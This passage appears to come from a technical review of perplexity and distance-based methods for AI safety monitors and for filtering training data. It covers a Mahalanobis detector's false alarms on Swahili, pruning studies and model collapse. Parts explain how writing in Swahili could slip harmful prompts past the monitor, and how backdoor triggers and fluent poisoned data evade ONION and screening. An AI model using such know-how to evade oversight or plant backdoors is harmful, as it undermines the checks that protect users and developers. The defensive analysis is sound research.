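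A short calculation suggests why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose that the Swahili conversations lie close together, and that $D^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between their centre and the mean of the training data. If they make up a small share $\epsilon$ of the new training data, they widen the fitted Gaussian in their direction, and the squared distance falls to about

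$$\frac{D^2}{1+\epsilon D^2}$$

With 20 Swahili examples among 40,000 conversations, $\epsilon$ is 0.0005. A squared distance of 6,400 would then fall to about 1,520. The distance falls by a larger proportion when the new examples are further away.

The repair also widens the Gaussian for harmful conversations in Swahili, so the Mahalanobis detector would be less likely to flag them, and catching them would depend more on the guard model. An attacker might do better by writing in Swahili. The unchanged recall of 44.8% does not rule this out, because none of the unsafe test sets is in Swahili.

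### Finding the harmless novelties

The repair takes little work once somebody knows what to add. With Swahili, a reviewer can see at once what the flagged conversations have in common. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 safe conversations, of which 1,000 are in Swahili. At the rates above, the monitor flags 984 of the Swahili conversations and about 9,990 others, so roughly one alarm in eleven is for a Swahili conversation, and a reviewer would soon notice. But if only 20 of the million conversations concern some unusual hobby, the service must handle all million to collect 20 examples, and these are scattered among some 10,000 other alarms. Until somebody finds them, the monitor keeps flagging users who discuss the hobby.

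Someone who can read the language or knows the subject also has to confirm that the new conversations are harmless. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that adjusts a detector's threshold using as few expert labels as possible. (Its "false positives" are OOD inputs that the detector accepts, the opposite of the usage here.) Such a system could reduce the reviewers' work, but changing the threshold alone would not solve the problem of false alarms on Swahili. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flags 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations and 64.7% of the jailbreaks, so a threshold high enough to accept most of the Swahili would also let through most of the jailbreaks.

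The test also favoured the repair, because the added examples and the test conversations were of the same kind and translated from the same source. Swahili speakers write about other subjects and in other styles, and may mix in English. The remaining rate of 7.6% could be higher for them, and is already more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations.

Ganguly and colleagues reported steady AUROCs for T3 across languages, but the Swahili result suggests that a detector could also produce these by flagging nearly everything in an unfamiliar language, as the Mahalanobis detector did with Swahili. T3 may well be less prone to this, because at least one of its three encoders, BGE-M3, is multilingual and should embed a Swahili prompt close to its English translation. A proper test would need harmless and harmful conversations in the same language, which neither MOOD nor the T3 test provides.

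## Training experiments with perplexity as a filter on generated data

Developers can also use perplexity to choose which texts to train a model on. Interest in this has grown as language models have begun to write more training examples than anyone could read. Filtering training data is easier in one way than filtering incoming prompts, where a mistake blocks a user or lets an attack through. A training filter can discard many good examples with little harm, as long as the remaining ones make a better training set.

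A full experiment has five steps:

1. Generate examples, usually by having a language model answer a set of questions.
2. Compute the perplexity of each example with a scoring model. For questions and answers, this is normally the perplexity of the answer given the question.
3. Keep the examples in a chosen band of scores, such as the middle half.
4. Train a model, the student, on those examples.
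5. Train another copy of the student on a random selection of the same size, and compare the two.

The last step matters because generated data are often repetitive. If a student trains as well on the half that the filter keeps as on all the examples, the filter may not be the reason, since any half might have worked. Several of the papers below omit this step.

### Pruning web text

The method comes from work on web pages, where earlier filters removed text with high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, on the assumption that such text was unnatural. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared low, middle and high perplexity bands in *When Less is More*. They split 7.6 billion tokens of web text, already cleaned with simple rules, into pieces of 2,048 tokens. They ranked the pieces by perplexity and kept the bottom, middle or top 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. On each selection they trained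 a student with 124 million parameters from scratch, always for the same number of steps, so students with less data repeated it more often. They then measured each student's perplexity on other web pages from the same source.

Text in the middle band of perplexity worked best. When a 52-billion-parameter model scored the data, training on the middle half gave a test perplexity 0.97% lower than training on the full dataset, and the middle 30% gave one 0.80% lower. Random selections did worse than the middle band at every size. The text with the lowest perplexity was the worst choice. Judging by the paper's examples, much of it is boilerplate such as website terms of use, from which a student model probably has little to learn.

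The student's perplexity also depended on the scoring model. The best student whose data was pruned with the 52-billion-parameter scorer had a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best one whose data was pruned with a 124-million-parameter scorer. The large scorer's advantage over no pruning was under 1%, which implies that pruning with the small scorer raised the student's perplexity by about 1.3% compared with no pruning. Among small scorers, one trained on Wikipedia gave results 0.69% better than one trained on web pages. A scorer that had completed 55% of its training worked about as well as a finished one, but one that had completed only 14% was of little use.

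These gains are small and hardly appeared in other tasks. After fine-tuning on six standard language tasks, the student trained on the middle half averaged 64.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the one trained on everything. With a larger student of 1.5 billion parameters, pruning improved test perplexity by up to 1.5%, but some random selections also beat the full dataset.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best perplexity range to keep depends on the dataset. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best on the Pile, which combines many kinds of source, while keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma, which is mostly web text. Pruning with a scoring model of only 125 million parameters raised the average task score of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining data by up to 2.04 points.

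The two papers measured success differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the poor one that Marion and colleagues got with a small scorer. Ankner and colleagues judged students mainly by their performance on tasks, and found that pruning could improve it even when it made the student worse at predicting held-out text from the original dataset. Pruning changes the mix of text, so a student that has become more useful can still score worse on a test drawn from the old mix.

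### Four rules for choosing examples

Researchers who apply perplexity to question-and-answer data or code have adopted rules that partly conflict.

In *MM-GEN*, Joshi, Nushi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and answers about charts, diagrams and maps to train LLaVA-1.5, a smaller model that handles images and text. They ranked the answers by LLaVA's perplexity, given the image and the question, and kept the middle half. They reason that LLaVA can already produce the answers with the lowest perplexity, so it would learn little from them, while many of those with the highest perplexity are wrong, incomplete or malformed.

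Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, give much the same reasons for a milder rule, which drops only the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They train models to fill in missing passages of computer code. They make the examples by hiding passages in code from public repositories, so the work is better evidence about the rule than about generated data.

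A third group of researchers prefers text to which the student model already assigns high probability. Training a model on answers unlike its own can make it worse at other tasks, and this concerns them more than wasted examples do. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written reference solutions in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, had an average perplexity of 4.83 under Llama 3 8B, while the model's own correct solutions averaged 1.16.

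Their method leaves every example in place but ignores surprising tokens. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities from the student before training and $p$ those during training. For a question $x$ with an answer $y$, the student minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }1/p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\le\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the usual threshold of $\tau=2.5$, the student does not learn to produce tokens that it initially gave a probability below 0.4, but it still reads them as context for later tokens. The researchers applied this filter to the datasets' reference answers instead of generating new ones, which would take more compute.

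In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) use the same preference to choose between ways of generating answers, such as asking Claude for a direct answer or asking GPT-4o to work step by step. They score a sample of 50 answers from each method, then generate the whole training set with the method that scores lowest.

They found that ordinary perplexity can easily be misleading. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, deliberately repetitive answers had a perplexity of 4.55 under Mistral 7B, compared with 6.28 for direct answers from GPT-4o, although Mistral was unlikely to write so repetitively itself. Their remedy was self-aligned perplexity, which is measured after showing the model being trained its own answer to a different question as an example of style. On school mathematics problems, ordinary perplexity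 was lower for Claude's direct answers (1.96) than for its step-by-step ones (2.09), but Mistral reached 59.2% accuracy after training on the direct answers and 62.7% after training on the step-by-step ones. Self-aligned perplexity matched this ranking, with a lower value for the step-by-step answers (2.26) than for the direct ones (2.45).

The fourth rule compares two models. Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, want to pass on what a fine-tuned model has learned when the original fine-tuning data are no longer available. They start from five example questions and have GPT-4o write more like them. The fine-tuned model $F$ and its base model $B$ both answer each question, giving $y_F$ and $y_B$. The fine-tuned model then scores both answers, and the question passes if

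$$\text{PPL}_F(y_F)<1.5\le\text{PPL}_F(y_B)$$

The student trains on $y_F$. The rule looks for questions that $F$ answers confidently and on which it finds the base model's answer less likely, since fine-tuning has presumably changed something there. In terms of averages, the expected difference between the log-perplexities of $y_B$ and $y_F$ is

$$H(p_B)-H(p_F)+\text{KL}(p_B\,\|\,p_F)$$

The first two terms measure how much more certain fine-tuning has made the model. The last, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. On a question unrelated to the fine-tuning, the whole expression should be close to zero.

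### Ten examples under the four rules

A hypothetical example with ten answers from a fine-tuned model shows how much the rules differ in what they select. The second column gives the student's perplexity for each answer. The next two give the fine-tuned model's perplexity for its own answer and for the base model's answer to the same question.

| Answer | Student | Own answer | Base answer | Middle half | Drop the ends | Likelier half | Two models |
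|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial sum | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – | – | keep | – |
| 2. Stock disclaimer | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | – | keep | keep | – |
| 3. Correct but repetitive | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 4. Ordinary and correct | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 5. Fluent but wrong | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 6. Correct, unfamiliar method | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | keep | keep | – | keep |
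| 7. Correct, terse notation | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | keep | keep | – | – |
| 8. Correct, rare technical terms | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | – | keep | – | keep |
| 9. Correct, written in dialect | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | – | keep | – | – |
| 10. Garbled text | 40 | 9.0 | 12 | – | – | – | – |

Five per cent of ten examples is half an example, so here the milder rule drops one whole answer at each end. The "likelier half" rule selects whole examples for being likely text, whereas the published methods apply that preference to tokens or to ways of generating answers.

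All four rules reject the garbled text, and only the mildest accepts the correct answer in dialect. All four accept the fluent wrong answer. Its wording isn't unusual, so perplexity can't separate it from the correct answer above it. Developers who can check answers, by running code or comparing final results, should do that as well.

### What the comparisons isolate

The clearest test of a filter on generated data comes from Guan and colleagues. They ran their method without the filter, and also with filters that kept questions on which both answers were likely or both were unlikely. The pipeline keeps generating until it has a fixed number of examples, so the version without a filter is in effect a random selection. The students' accuracies were:

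| Test and student | Before training | Two-model rule | No filter | Both likely | Both unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Gemma 7B | 40.0% | 44.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| School mathematics, Llama 2 13B | 27.9% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| Python exercises, Gemma 7B | 37.8% | 51.2% | 35.8% | 39.5% | 34.4% |
| Python exercises, Llama 2 13B | 36.9% | 40.2% | 29.4% | 37.4% | 30.2% |

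Training on unfiltered data made every student model worse, while training on filtered data improved them all. Both parts of the filtering rule contribute. Students gained at most 1.7 points from examples where the fine-tuned model assigned high probability to both its own answer and the base model's, and they lost accuracy when trained on examples where it assigned low probability to both.

The mathematics result for Gemma seems odd at first because the fine-tuned model that generated the answers solved only 15.2% of the test problems, far fewer than the student could solve before training. Many of the unfiltered answers were probably wrong, and the filter may have helped mainly by removing answers that had high perplexity under the smaller model. Counting the correct answers among those the filter accepted would test this explanation.

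The improvement may also come partly from which questions the pipeline generated, because it bases each new batch on accepted examples. The rule does not require the exact base model. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated general-purpose model, accuracy in mathematics was still 43.8%. This makes the method more practical, but it weakens the claim that the score isolates what fine-tuning changed.

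Wu and colleagues also compared their rule with a random one. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the Python exercises while ignoring different quarters of the tokens, and measured the relative change in accuracy on the exercises and on four other tests:

| Tokens ignored | Python exercises | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25.2% | −38.2% |
| A random quarter | −15.6% | −8.6% |
| The least surprising quarter | −18.7% | −7.9% |
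| The most surprising quarter | 0.0% | +0.4% |

Ignoring surprising tokens was clearly best, but ignoring any quarter of the tokens provided most of the protection on other tests. Even the best version only prevented harm and did not improve the student's performance on the exercises. But with Llama 3 8B, the same method improved accuracy on the exercises by 3.2%.

Much of the damage also depended on the learning rate. At a rate 200 times lower, ordinary fine-tuning reduced Gemma's accuracy on the exercises by only 0.5% and on the other tests by 4.7%. Ignoring surprising tokens still did better, raising accuracy by 0.7% and 0.5%. Comparing a filter with unfiltered training at a single learning rate may therefore overstate the filter's value.

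A small share of tokens seems to account for most of the loss on other tests. Ignoring only the tokens with a perplexity above 1,000, about 6% of them, reduced that loss from 38.2% to 2.9%. It would help to know what these tokens are, since in code they could be unusual spacing or line endings rather than anything to do with programming.

Ignoring surprising tokens during fine-tuning also changed the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. For Llama 3 8B, the size of the change was 0.55 rather than 17.75. Small changes alone were not enough to prevent forgetting. Three other set-ups used standard methods to limit the change to between 0.54 and 0.75, but accuracy on other tests still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%. A fourth, which penalised the student for departing from its original predictions, lost only 0.2% on the other tests and gained 2.2% on the exercises, close to the results of ignoring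 surprising tokens.

The evidence for the middle half is weaker because Joshi and colleagues compare the filtered data mainly with the full set rather than a random half. Training on all the generated chart questions raised LLaVA's accuracy on charts from 18.2% to 33.0%, and training on the filtered half raised it almost as much. The filtered half did slightly better than the full set on diagrams and 3% worse on maps. These results show that training on half of the data worked nearly as well as training on all of it, but not that the middle half was better than any other half.

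Yu and colleagues did not train a version without the perplexity filter, so the effect of dropping the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest is unknown. Their models improved on the originals, but the researchers had also selected the most complex examples for training and changed how they hid passages of code.

Ren, Chen and Liu treat choosing a generation method at random as the relevant baseline. Average accuracy was 64.19% with the methods that self-aligned perplexity selected and 62.97% across all methods. Always using Claude's direct answers, the best fixed choice, gave an accuracy within 0.66 points of that of the selected methods. The choice of method made more difference on tasks where additional training data still helped.

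### Whether a larger scoring model is better

The 52-billion-parameter scorer selected better web text than the small one, but a larger scorer gave worse results in the experiment with ignored tokens. When Wu and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to pick which tokens to ignore when training the 2B model, accuracy fell by 7.3% on the exercises and 3.8% on the other tests, whereas using the 2B model's own scores had prevented nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The larger model probably assigned high probabilities to some tokens that were improbable under the smaller one, so those tokens were not ignored.

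The two experiments used the perplexity score for different purposes. A student model trained from scratch needs good text, which a large model may be better at recognising. If the student already has skills to preserve, it needs text close to its own predictions, and only its own probabilities measure that closeness directly.

Yu and colleagues compared training a Qwen model on code filtered by its own scores with training it on code filtered by the scores of a different model, Seed-Coder. On a test of completing code across several files, the rate of exact matches was 51.2% with Qwen's own scores and 50.3% with Seed-Coder's. On two further tests, the difference was at most 0.1 points. Each filter removed only a tenth of the examples, so the two training sets may have been similar.

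### Loss of variety

A perplexity filter can improve the average example while making the set less varied. Correct answers that use rare terms or unusual methods tend to have high perplexity, so a strict upper limit removes them along with the errors. Joshi and colleagues attribute their 3% loss on maps to a similar effect. The number of possible questions about a map grows quickly with the number of places on it, and the unfiltered set covered more of those questions.

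If each model trains on the filtered output of the one before, the losses add up. Suppose that examples vary along one dimension and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A model fits this distribution, generates many new examples, scores them with its own probabilities and discards some. The next model fits a normal distribution to the remaining examples and repeats the process. The standard deviation becomes:

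| Examples retained | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A large random selection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All but the top and bottom 5% by perplexity | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| The middle half by perplexity | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| The half with the lowest perplexity | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Every perplexity rule reduces the variety of the generated data, even a rule that also discards the most typical examples, because the discarded outliers contribute more to the spread. Real text varies in far more ways than this, and a developer would rarely repeat the process without adding new data.

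Generated data can lose variety even without a filter. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, and rare content disappeared. As errors built up, they also produced sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

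An upper limit on perplexity would remove some of the accumulated errors, but it would also remove rare content that was still correct, which could make the loss of such content worse. The experiment did not include such a filter.

Adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, is a more reliable protection. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that this prevented collapse in several kinds of model. They also proved a result for linear regression. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the error after $n$ rounds is at most the first round's error multiplied by

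$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

Using generated data from several sources may also help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on text from several models preserved more variety in a student model's output than fine-tuning on text from one model.

More varied training data does not always raise accuracy. Ren, Chen and Liu trained three student models on three tasks, using 1,000 answers either from the best single method or divided among the three best. The mixture gave higher accuracy in six of the nine cases, but its average was slightly lower, at 67.1% against 67.3%. When Llama 3 was trained to choose calls to software tools, the mixture gave much lower accuracy, at 49.0% against 54.7%.

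In one small test, ignoring surprising tokens during training reduced the variety of a model's answers about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer 100 mathematics questions four times each and measured how much the answers to each question overlapped. The overlap score rose from 20.5 before training to 40.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.8 after fine-tuning that ignored surprising tokens. Both kinds of fine-tuning used a very low learning rate. The test measured wording, so it can't show whether the model lost rare knowledge.

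### Dialects and non-native English

Text in a dialect can have high perplexity only because the scoring model has seen little of it. A filter with an upper perplexity limit would remove a larger share of that text than of standard English, so the next model would see even less of it. A scorer trained on Wikipedia worked well for web text, but it could make this worse because encyclopaedia articles use a formal standard style.

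There is good evidence that other filters remove text in some dialects more often than in others, but less evidence that perplexity filters do. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), cited by Marion and colleagues, found that the banned-word list used to clean C4 removed 42% of the documents most likely to be in African American English and 6.2% of those most likely to be in White American English. That filter worked by matching words, so the figures do not carry over to perplexity filters.

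A training filter that drops the lowest-perplexity examples might remove writing by non-native English speakers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested detectors of machine-written text, many of which treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary made the text easier to predict.

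The training experiments above test students on mathematics, code, images and standard English tasks, so either loss would hardly affect their accuracy figures. A developer could check for these losses by comparing each dialect's share of the data before and after filtering, and by testing the student on questions in those dialects.

### Removing the words that raise perplexity

Perplexity can also be used to defend against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants training examples that teach a model to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. The simplest triggers are rare words inserted where they make no sense.

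Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence against such triggers in *ONION*. It cleans each input before a possibly compromised model reads it. For a sentence $s$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole sentence and of the sentence without each word in turn. The suspicion score of a word is

$$f_i=\text{PPL}(s)-\text{PPL}(s\text{ without }w_i)$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the user sets using clean examples. Suppose a film review contains a meaningless string and has a perplexity of 900. Removing the string lowers the perplexity to 120, so the string scores 780. Removing only the word "wonderful" raises the perplexity to 950, so that word scores −50 and stays. Because ONION compares a sentence with the same sentence missing one word, it can find a single odd word even when the sentence's overall perplexity would pass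 an ordinary filter.

In tests on text classifiers, ONION reduced the attacks' success rate by over 40% on average and had little effect on accuracy for normal inputs. It needs one extra perplexity calculation per word, which is fast for a short review but slow for a long document. It can also delete rare names, technical terms and misspelt words that matter to the meaning.

The larger limitation is that a trigger doesn't have to be an odd word. In *Hidden Killer* (2021), Qi, Li and colleagues showed that a grammatical pattern can act as a trigger, and that such backdoors largely survived ONION. Deleting words one at a time reveals nothing when no single word is unusual, just as perplexity filters on prompts miss fluent jailbreaks.

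### Harmful data that reads normally

Screening training data for strange text can also miss harmful data that is fluent. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that fluent training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

In experiments on small models, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can make the poison more effective (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, 2026).
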